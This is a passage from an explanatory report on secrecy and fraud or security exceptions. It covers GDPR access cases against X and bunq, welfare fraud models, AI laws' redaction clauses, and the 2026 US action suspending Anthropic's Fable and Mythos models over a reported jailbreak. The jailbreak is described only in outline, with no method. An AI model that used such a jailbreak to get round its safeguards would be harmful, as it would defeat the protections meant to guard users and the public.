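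The access order gave X one month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X offered some information in August 2024 on condition that Mekić sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done everything it could. In March 2025 the court said that X was able to comply and had chosen to provide only limited information.

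Such an agreement had some merit as a compromise, because it would have let Mekić see his own file while keeping the details from anyone who wanted to study them for weaknesses. But he researched such systems for a living and had never agreed to be restricted, and the agreement would have barred him from discussing what one had done to him.

### What the judges found under the black bars

X eventually released the Guano notes with large passages blacked out, and appealed. By then Mekić had received about 10% of the data X held on him, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

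Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš wrote their opinion for this appeal without payment. They thought a printout from Guano was unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. They also argued that the notes showed only the results of X's moderation and did not directly reveal its logic. They objected that X had blacked out even the dates of its actions, although the CJEU has held that log files fall under the right of access.

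The Court of Appeal decided the case on 14 April 2026. It read the unredacted notes itself and examined each kind of redaction, so it did not have to choose between X's general description of the danger and the researchers' general reassurance. The *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) of ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy, describes the results.

| Material | What the court found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
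| Content labels, such as "not safe for work" | X could not explain why showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems | Disclose |
| Advertising labels | They showed only a level of reliability and left the underlying logic untouched, and a commercial interest alone weighed too little | Disclose |
| Spam labels | There were few of them, some were out of date, and X had not made a concrete risk plausible | Disclose |
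| Account security data | They differed little from what Mekić already knew | Disclose |
| Technical data | X offered only generalities | Disclose |
| Employees' names | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić had no interest in them | Withhold |
| Exact times of automated actions | They could reveal how fast X's systems react, which bots could exploit | Withhold the time, give the day |

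The account security data are the most surprising item on the list, since a security exception is supposed to protect data with that label. But the court considered what the entries contained, and Mekić already knew most of it, so secrecy protected little. A spammer would likewise learn little from an outdated spam label, since X may no longer use the filter behind it.

X's secrecy claim over the timestamps succeeded because X could identify the fact, who would misuse it and how. Someone who runs a thousand bots could use exact times to estimate how long a new account can post before X's systems catch it, and then replace each account just before that moment. Mekić needed to know the day X acted against him but had much less use for the exact second. The court met nearly all of both sides' interests by giving the date and leaving out the hour.

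The two exceptions also have different justifications. The employees' names have nothing to do with evasion, and X would have been entitled to withhold them even if its systems had been completely public.

### A concrete harm for each item

The rulings can be read as a single test, although no court has stated it in this form. The company must identify the particular item it wants to withhold and show what harm would follow if the person concerned saw it. It must also show that withholding less would not prevent that harm. If the proof itself is sensitive, the company can show it to the judge in a closed review. Uber and Ola failed because they did not identify individual items. X failed on five kinds of material because it described risks that could apply to almost any information about almost any user.

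A company could object that the test looks at one user at a time. Mekić's labels may be harmless on their own, but a fraud ring could file access requests for a thousand accounts and compare the labels to see which conduct triggers which response. The ring can already experiment by watching which accounts survive, but access requests would make this easier. Irion and her colleagues thought the added risk would be limited if other users followed Mekić's example, because the notes contain outcomes and not rules. The GDPR also gives the right of access to real people, so a ring would have to pose as many of them. X did not make such a case, but a company could support the objection with evidence, such as records of coordinated accounts, and a court could then treat recent spam labels differently from old ones.

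A more practical objection is the amount of work that justifying redactions would create for the company. ICTRecht advises organisations to record in the file, before a dispute begins, why disclosing each redacted item would be risky. X has hundreds of millions of users, but the same items recur across their files. It could assess each type of label once, apply the result to everyone who has it, and review the assessment when the system changes.

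A company's loss in court does not prove that the risk it claimed wasn't real. Judges in these cases decided whether the company had substantiated its claim, and they had no data on what fraudsters did after a disclosure. A company facing a real risk could lose because it explained the risk poorly, although it would usually have the evidence to do better. Courts can also uphold secrecy, as one did for the Dutch bank bunq.

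Even claimants who win learn only about their own cases, because the right of access covers people's own data and the reasons for decisions about them. Mekić would not have learned from it how many other people X wrongly hid that week, and the drivers would not have learned how often Uber's software flags innocent people for fraud.

### Two and a half years for five days

X restricted Mekić's account for five days, and it took him two and a half years to win access to nearly all of his file. He was an expert on the subject, he could represent himself in the district court, and three academics wrote an opinion on his case for free. In 2025 the court refused to increase the accumulated penalties because he had told X that he would not collect them for the time being. Few people who lose an account have his advantages, and someone who relies on the account for income has less time to wait. In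 the Uber cases, a union and its allies provided support that a single driver lacked, but the two drivers still had to return to court to enforce their victory.

The regulator announced Uber's fine six years after the complaint that led to it and four years after the conduct had ended. More than 170 drivers had backed the complaint, but the fine gave none of them an explanation of why the software had locked them out.

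Two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government about the X judgment within days, and the state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), answered in June. In a collective claim against Uber, the foundation WIE International argues that the company also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. A collective claim spares drivers from suing one by one, but these allegations concern pay and work, not bans for fraud.

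## How do banks and welfare agencies use the fraud exception?

Uber chose to say little about its fraud checks, but banks are sometimes legally required to stay silent. Anti-money-laundering laws oblige them to monitor customers' payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities, and forbid them to tell the customer about the report. Welfare agencies are under no such ban, but several have kept their fraud models secret, arguing that claimants would otherwise adapt to them.

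### The ban on tipping off

Suppose the camera seller's money goes into a new bank account, and the bank's monitoring software flags three large deposits in one week. An employee looks at them and sends a report to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports for investigators. In Britain this is called a suspicious activity report, and in the Netherlands it is a report of an unusual transaction. If the seller were a money launderer and learned of the report, she could move the money before the police acted. Telling her about the report is called "tipping off", and in Britain a bank employee can go to prison for it.

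The Dutch ban is narrower than its reputation. Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, reproduces the text in a ruling. A bank must keep secret:

- the report itself;
- any further information it gives the financial intelligence unit;
- the fact that a report has led, or will lead, to an investigation;
- consultations about whether to report a transaction.

The list does not include the reasons for closing an account. Official guidance lets lawyers, notaries and tax advisers tell clients that an activity is illegal and advise against it. Banks do not have that permission, but the guidance shows that a professional can discuss a client's conduct without revealing a report.

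Banks nevertheless have an incentive not to explain any account closures. If a bank gave reasons for every closure except those that followed a suspicious activity report, customers who received no reason could infer that they had been reported. Employees also risk prosecution if they disclose too much, but at most a complaint if they disclose too little. A cautious bank may therefore stop explaining any closures, including those of customers it never reported. This is exception creep, because the ban on disclosing reports is being applied to customers who mostly have no report to protect.

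A bank could avoid the problem by telling every customer whose account it closes which conduct led to the closure, and never mentioning reports. Some explanations would still make a launderer suspicious, such as that his deposits do not match his income, but an abrupt closure would probably do the same.

### The bunq judgment

The Dutch online bank bunq defended its secrecy in court against a customer, Brenno de Winter, a cybersecurity expert and privacy activist. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, bunq's software flagged one of his payments, and bunq asked for documents showing where his income came from. The bank blocked his accounts before the deadline it had set, then unblocked them the day he sent the documents.

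De Winter asked Bunq for his data and the logic behind the investigation. Bunq gave him, among other things, his risk score, the number of his payments and the public sources it had consulted about him. It refused to explain further how it had selected him, arguing that this would expose trade secrets and help criminals bypass its system.

The Hague District Court ruled for bunq on 9 September 2024. It first considered whether software alone had made the decision. In the key paragraph of the judgment, quoted in *De belangrijkste ontwikkelingen van afgelopen jaar* (Zwenne, 2024), the judges wrote that an algorithm produces the alert without human involvement, but an alert has no effect until someone acts on it. A bunq employee had decided to investigate. Staff had then requested the documents, blocked the accounts (wrongly, because it was too early), assessed what De Winter sent and lifted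 the block. The court therefore found that the decision was not solely automated, so bunq did not have to explain the system's logic.

The judges relied largely on bunq's own account, much as the Amsterdam district court had relied on Uber's. But the human involvement in De Winter's case was real. Bunq's staff asked the customer for evidence and changed the outcome when it arrived, though this did not prevent the premature block.

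The court also upheld bunq's refusal to say more about the investigation, under Article 41(1)(d) of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR, which allows exceptions for preventing crime. It held that the bank's interest in meeting its anti-money-laundering duties and helping to prevent crime outweighed De Winter's interest in knowing why it had investigated him. It added that he had some explanation, because he knew that a payment had triggered the investigation and could see all his payments. But a list of payments does not show why one of them looked suspicious.

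The gaming argument is strong when applied to money launderers, but the court accepted it for the whole investigation. If the court had checked each item, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal later did with X's redactions, it might have separated bunq's detection rules from harmless facts about a customer the bank had already cleared.

Lawyers at A&O Shearman think a bank could also withhold its models under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, the exception for the rights of others. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read that exception more narrowly in the Uber case, so banks have a stronger argument under the crime-prevention clause.

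The trade publication Computable reported that De Winter announced an appeal. He believes that bunq uses algorithms both to screen payments and to classify customers by risk, and he points to a 2022 case between bunq and the Dutch central bank, which showed that bunq used AI in its anti-money-laundering checks. If employees rely heavily on such a classification, the score itself could count as a decision under the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment.

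### A reason for the closure, but not the file

Four months after the judgment, Kifid had to decide what bunq owed a customer whose account it had closed. The man had opened the account in February 2024, and bunq closed it five weeks later, citing "unusual activities" and misuse of its services for illegal purposes. It held his balance for four months. He said the money was €14,000 from an inheritance. When he asked for an explanation, bunq said the tipping-off ban prevented it from giving one.

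Kifid disagreed, holding that the law required bunq to keep any report secret but not its reason for ending the relationship. Since bunq had refused to substantiate its suspicion, Kifid treated the suspicion as unproven and told the bank to restore the relationship within four weeks. During the proceedings, bunq had discovered that the customer no longer lived in the European Economic Area. This was a better ground, but bunq could not use it to justify a closure it had already made for another reason.

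The customer did not get the investigation file because Kifid, following the Hague court, held that it could reveal what triggers bunq's monitoring system. Dutch law lets a bank refuse access to personal data where this is necessary and proportionate to keep its reports secret. Kifid considered it enough to tell him that the system had detected possible illegal activity, that his payments had triggered it and that the bank had then investigated.

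This division is workable, but Kifid's ruling was not binding, and Bunq could apparently close the account again on the residence ground. After the ruling, the customer still knew little beyond the bank's general suspicion, so he could not answer it.

Later rulings were binding. In a case Kifid (2026) decided in March, bunq had closed an account partly because the customer dealt in cryptocurrency. Kifid rejected this ground because bunq sells cryptocurrency through its own app and had not named the transactions, patterns or risk factors that worried it. But Kifid upheld the closure because bunq also showed that the customer had linked about 100 payment cards to the account, used them to travel by train and blocked them before the railway could collect the fares. The customer did not dispute this.

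In another binding case, Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0373* (2026), bunq said only that the customer's use of the account did not fit its terms, and it missed its chance to add to that defence. Kifid held that the bank had to prove it was entitled to close the account, and ordered it to make the account available again.

Saying more about the customer's conduct helped bunq in the train case, and it did not have to reveal how its monitoring software works. It lost the other two cases because it stayed silent. Banks therefore have a practical reason to explain account closures, but only if the customer complains.

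### An American list and a Slovenian account

A bank can also refuse to open an account, though EU law gives applicants more protection in this case. Anyone legally resident in the EU has a right to a basic payment account, which covers deposits, withdrawals, transfers and card payments. But a bank must refuse to open one if doing so would breach anti-money-laundering rules.

In 2022 a Slovenian bank refused to open a basic account for a man because he was on a sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). He had never been convicted of the offence behind the listing, and none of the United Nations, the EU or Slovenia had sanctioned him. The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 11 June that such a listing does not by itself justify a refusal, according to *Banking services* (2026), its press release on case C-81/24. The bank must assess the individual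 risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, and may refuse only if it finds it cannot manage that risk with measures proportionate to its nature and size.

The listing can still count against an applicant as one factor among others. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq (2026) reports that the bank, OTP Banka, had relied only on the list match. The judges also considered that a basic account carries less risk than an ordinary one because its functions are limited. The analysis notes that the underlying directive warns banks not to use anti-money-laundering rules as a pretext for turning away less profitable customers.

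Under the same directive, a bank that rejects an applicant must immediately give its specific reasons in writing, unless disclosure would undermine national security or the fight against money laundering. The judgment leaves this ordinary security exception in place. OTP Banka issued no written decision, and the lawyers took this as a sign that it had made no genuine assessment. After the judgment, a bank may be entitled to withhold its assessment from the applicant, but it must have made one that a court can examine.

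The ruling is about basic accounts and people who want to open one. It does not cover how a bank should treat existing customers like De Winter, who have ordinary accounts.

### Ninety days' notice in Britain

British banks closed an estimated 408,000 accounts in 2023–24, about nine times the 45,091 they closed in 2016–17. The figures come from a freedom of information request by The Telegraph, reported in *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* by the British consumer organisation Which?. They do not show how many closures were related to crime.

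Since 28 April 2026, providers have had to give 90 days' notice of a closure instead of two months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The notice must give reasons that are "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure (regulation quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) and mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The rules on account closures contain exceptions, including one that lets providers comply with financial crime law. A bank can therefore still close an account without notice or reasons in some of the cases where a wrongful accusation does the most harm. The rules most clearly help customers whom banks drop for commercial or reputational reasons. According to ShootingUK's *Debanked*, these include shooting clubs, whose trade association has been discussing the problem with the banking industry.

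The rules also protect only accounts opened on or after 28 April. Which? found that providers may decide whether to extend them to older contracts. Most customers will depend on that choice for years to come.

### A risk model that the judges could not check

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, housing and education. Software compared the combined records with a risk model and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, two well-known writers and the trade union federation FNV sued the state.

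The Dutch state refused to disclose the risk model and indicators used by SyRI, its fraud-detection system, even to the judges, because people could then adapt their behaviour. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do so. But it held that the law failed to strike a fair balance with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough.

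Secrecy was the main weakness in the state's defence of SyRI. The claimants suspected that the system used large-scale data mining and self-learning software, while the state said it simply compared records. Without seeing the model, the judges could not tell who was right. They also could not check whether the software had linked poverty or an immigrant background to fraud, a risk they took seriously because of where the state used it. The state did not automatically tell people that the system had reported them, so few could have challenged a mistake.

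The state could have offered the court a closed review, as X later accepted for its internal notes. The judges could then have tested the state's claim that the model was simple, though the state would still have had to defend a system that pooled so much information about so many people.

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Dutch lawmakers later passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private organisations, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

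### What the British department's own analysis found

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is a loan that covers the weeks before the first payment. An official reviews each application that the software flags. The department has resisted requests for details of its models, arguing that the details would help people cheat. In 2024 it said that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

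In December 2024 the Guardian published findings from the department's fairness analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis, dated February 2024, found statistically significant differences in how the software treated people according to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for race, sex or religion, among other characteristics. It said that a human always makes the final decision.

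The released copy hid which ages or nationalities the software selected too often. This redaction could help stop a gang that invents applicants from giving them the characteristics that attract the least attention, but a real claimant cannot change her age or nationality to suit an algorithm. The redaction also keeps the people most often wrongly suspected from learning that they are. The department could have published the size of the differences and how much they harmed innocent claimants in each group, and shown the sensitive details to an independent reviewer.

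Another of the department's systems, which selects housing benefit claims for local councils to check, shows how much a simple error rate can reveal. According to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian reported in June 2024, a pilot had suggested that 64% of the claims the system rated high-risk would involve a wrong payment. The actual share was between 34% and 37% in each of the next three years. About two in three selected claims were therefore correct, and more than 200,000 people had gone through an unnecessary review.

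Without these percentages, nobody could have seen the gap between the pilot and the results, and they would not help anyone evade the software. They do not prove that the software is useless, because claims chosen at random might contain far fewer errors.

The department has promised to report regularly to Parliament on bias in its models. A law passed in 2025 will also let it require banks to search for claimants whose accounts suggest they are not entitled to a benefit. If a bank flags a claimant by mistake, the department could then wrongly flag them too.

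### A Swedish model tested from outside

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning from 2013 to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. Parents receive this money when they stay at home with a sick child. An investigation can delay a payment, and investigators have wide powers to collect information about the family.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of the system in November 2024. The agency had refused to give the reporters details of the model, arguing that people could use them to avoid its checks. The reporters instead obtained data from a supervisory body on about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked roughly 1,000 of them at random, and the software had picked the rest.

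The test was possible because the random group showed how often different kinds of people actually made mistakes in their claims. The reporters found that the software disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. It also flagged innocent members of these groups more often than other innocent claimants. Amnesty International reviewed the findings and called on the agency to stop using the system.

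The agency replied that it complied with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it, whether or not the software had flagged them. But a parent who eventually gets the money may still have gone through an investigation for no good reason. The data were also seven years old when the reporters published. A later version of the model could have performed better or worse, but only the agency could have shown this, and it had chosen not to.

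By late 2025 the agency had reportedly stopped using the model, and Sweden's data protection authority was examining it. Neither the British nor the Swedish findings required anyone to publish source code or thresholds.

### Fraud clauses in AI laws

Legislators have also written fraud exceptions into laws on AI. The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" uses. Annex III of the Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

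High-risk status brings requirements including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A bank customer wrongly flagged by a fraud model normally cannot use that right and must rely on the GDPR, which is subject to the crime-prevention exceptions that defeated De Winter. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest.

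The fraud exception appears in the entry on credit. The entry on public benefits, which covers software that helps authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, has no such exception. A welfare agency could still argue that a model does not assess anyone's entitlement if it only selects files for inspection. The British and Swedish agencies both stressed that officials make the final decisions, so this argument may matter more in practice than any written exception.

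Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally worded, did not treat anti-fraud technology as high-risk unless it used facial recognition or made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", for example about a loan or a job. This would have kept the cases that matter most to customers in the high-risk category, but another clause said that the Act did not restrict a company's ability to prevent or detect fraud by means other than facial recognition. A company could have used that clause to argue for the broader exemption that the definition had denied it. The legislature later postponed the Act to 30 June 2026 and went on debating a narrower replacement, so the 2024 wording shows how lawmakers drafted the exception but is not a guide to the duties now in force.

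The main fraud exception in the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making limits what businesses must disclose. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including whether to provide a bank account. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people in advance how they use the technology and explain its results on request, but may leave out details that would compromise their ability to resist fraud or respond to security incidents.

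An earlier draft of California's rules also had a security and fraud exception to the right to opt out of automated decisions. Under the final rules, a business generally does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Bank customers may gain less from this than it appears, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

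| Law | What the fraud clause lifts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for financial fraud detection, including the Article 86 explanation | No equivalent clause for public benefits |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | High-risk duties for anti-fraud technology | Duties return if the technology is a substantial factor in a consequential decision |
| California regulations | Duty to reveal details that would weaken fraud defences | The rest of the explanation remains due |

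The Californian clause most closely fits the argument that disclosure helps people game the system, because it protects sensitive details but still requires an explanation. The European clause exempts a whole category of software, even when an explanation would not help a fraudster.

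## What do AI laws let developers and governments keep secret?

The laws in the last section protect people whom software has judged. Newer laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to tell the public how they guard against catastrophes. These laws also contain security exceptions, often for stronger reasons. An explanation to a banned seller might help a fraudster keep an account, but a careless test report could help someone use a model to build a weapon. But no individual can request her own file from a developer, so the authorities usually have to check whether a secret is justified.

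### California's redaction clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

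Developers may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect public safety, American national security, or their own trade secrets and cybersecurity, or where another law requires it. They must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

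Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a dangerous virus. It could black out the name of the virus and the steps where the model helped. If it noted that it had removed details of a biological test to protect public safety, readers would still know that the test took place. Public safety would be a weaker reason to black out the score, because a score does not teach anyone to make a virus.

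California's SB 53 is stricter than the Digital Services Act in one respect, because it requires developers to explain their redactions to the public, while the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain theirs only to regulators. But a developer can shorten its explanation if it decides for itself that the full reasons are too sensitive to publish.

SB 53 does not give any authority routine access to the unredacted text. The state's Attorney General would have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit, which the five-year retention rule makes possible. The Act also sets no penalty for redacting too much. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and could argue that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a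 company that earns more than $500 million a year.

Two other provisions may deter abuse. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that redacted its bad results and left the good ones visible might break the law, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The Act also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates the Act. Some of these employees will have read the unredacted text, so they are well placed to notice a redaction that only hides something embarrassing.

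The Act asks developers only for summaries of their assessments, so they can keep a good deal secret without redacting anything. Even the state's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

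SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot obtain them. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reasoning is convincing while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but the exemption has no end date and applies whatever a report contains. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

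### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a redaction clause much like California's. The clause allows redactions on the same grounds and requires developers to describe the nature and justification of them where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

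The version signed in December 2025 contained stronger checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that it required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and its Attorney General, pay for a yearly independent audit, and publish a summary of the audit. Officials could then have compared the full and public versions of a protocol without waiting for a whistleblower. The firm's account of the final redaction clause mentions only a duty to keep the unredacted text.

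In the European Union, regulators can see AI safety documents that companies may withhold from the public. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, unredacted access to their safety frameworks and model reports. They publish only summaries, and only if and as far as they judge publication necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They may remove anything whose disclosure would weaken their safety or security measures, as well as sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to tell readers why.

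Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, the integrity of inspections, and public and national security when handling information they obtain. They may request only data they strictly need. Companies can therefore hand over complete documents with less fear of a leak, but a journalist who asked the Commission for a model report would probably face the kind of resistance that the request for X's risk assessment did.

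Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main legal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", so the Act does apply if a police force uses an intelligence agency's software to investigate burglaries. For excluded systems, there is no test of whether secrecy is necessary, unlike when a state restricts data rights under Article 23 of the GDPR.

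| Rule | Grounds for withholding | Reasons required | Who sees the full text | Penalty for overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Character and justification, as far as the concern permits | The developer, which keeps it for five years | None specific; up to $1 million if the document is not compliant |
| New York, RAISE Act, final version | The same | Nature and justification, where possible | The developer, which keeps it for five years | None specific; general fines |
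| EU code of practice | Effectiveness of safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information | None to the public | The AI Office | None in the code; breaches of the Act itself can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings, classified information | None to the public | The authorities that obtained it | None |
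| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defence or national security use | None | Nobody under the Act | None |

New York's general fines go up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations, according to a Mondaq comparison of SB 53 with the December 2025 version of New York's law.

### A classified test for new models

Governments also withhold information about their own decisions on AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

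The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with the government. The order does not authorise mandatory licences for new models. The White House said the process would help protect critical infrastructure and government networks. It also said the government was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation (PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*).

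The order gives no reason for classifying the test. One possible reason is that foreign governments could learn from a published test of hacking ability which attacks American agencies fear most. Another is that a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, which is the gaming argument applied to companies instead of sellers. But a company that doesn't know the threshold cannot tell whether its model will exceed it. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

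The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found risks in the order's design. Developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal computer systems could attract the attackers the order is meant to stop.

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

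On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. These require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad, and American rules can treat showing the technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an "is-informed" letter, which is a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access to the Fable and Mythos models by any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers.

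Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of that day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Officials said they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable.

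Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed the government knew of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

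The White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account in a post quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic evidently knew about a jailbreak, but could not tell from that alone why the government considered this one a threat to national security.

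The legal reason was also broad. In the letter, the department relied on powers to control technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. *Lawmakers demand answers*, a news report on the website of Rep. Liccardo, a Californian congressman, cites a copy of the letter published by Bloomberg.

Anthropic was in a similar position to the camera seller who received a notice of "suspicious activity", although it had far more ways to make itself heard. Publishing the jailbreak while people could still use Fable would have helped attackers, but explaining it fully to Anthropic in confidence would not have, because the company had built the safeguards and would have to repair them.

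*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, explains that the department regularly restricts chip sales to China through private, unpublished letters. The breadth of the directive's restriction was new. The article suggests that the department publish guidance on the type of threat, the steps that would remove it and the chance that other models had the same weakness, which it could do without publishing the jailbreak itself.

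Lawyers also doubted that export law allowed the restriction. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the rules a strained fit, partly because the Commerce Department had said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In May 2025, the same administration had withdrawn a rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked the department on 18 June to confirm its legal basis and explain how it distinguished between advanced models.

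The department first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to the German broadcaster DW. It then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Other developers could learn little from these statements about how to avoid a similar order.

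### Is the framework voluntary?

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners on 26 June and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The administration approved a broad release in July.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events turned a voluntary framework into an unofficial licence, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. OpenAI described what it received as a request, so the claim that it acted out of fear is an inference, though a reasonable one because the Anthropic letter had come only two weeks earlier.

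Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was legitimate. He imagines the government secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats, which would give one party early access to the newest models. He offers no evidence that this has happened. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

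### The framework that only participants may read

The administration completed its AI framework around 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and would show the details only to participating companies. The White House declined to comment and gave no security reason at that point. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. Officials could still have classified the framework separately.

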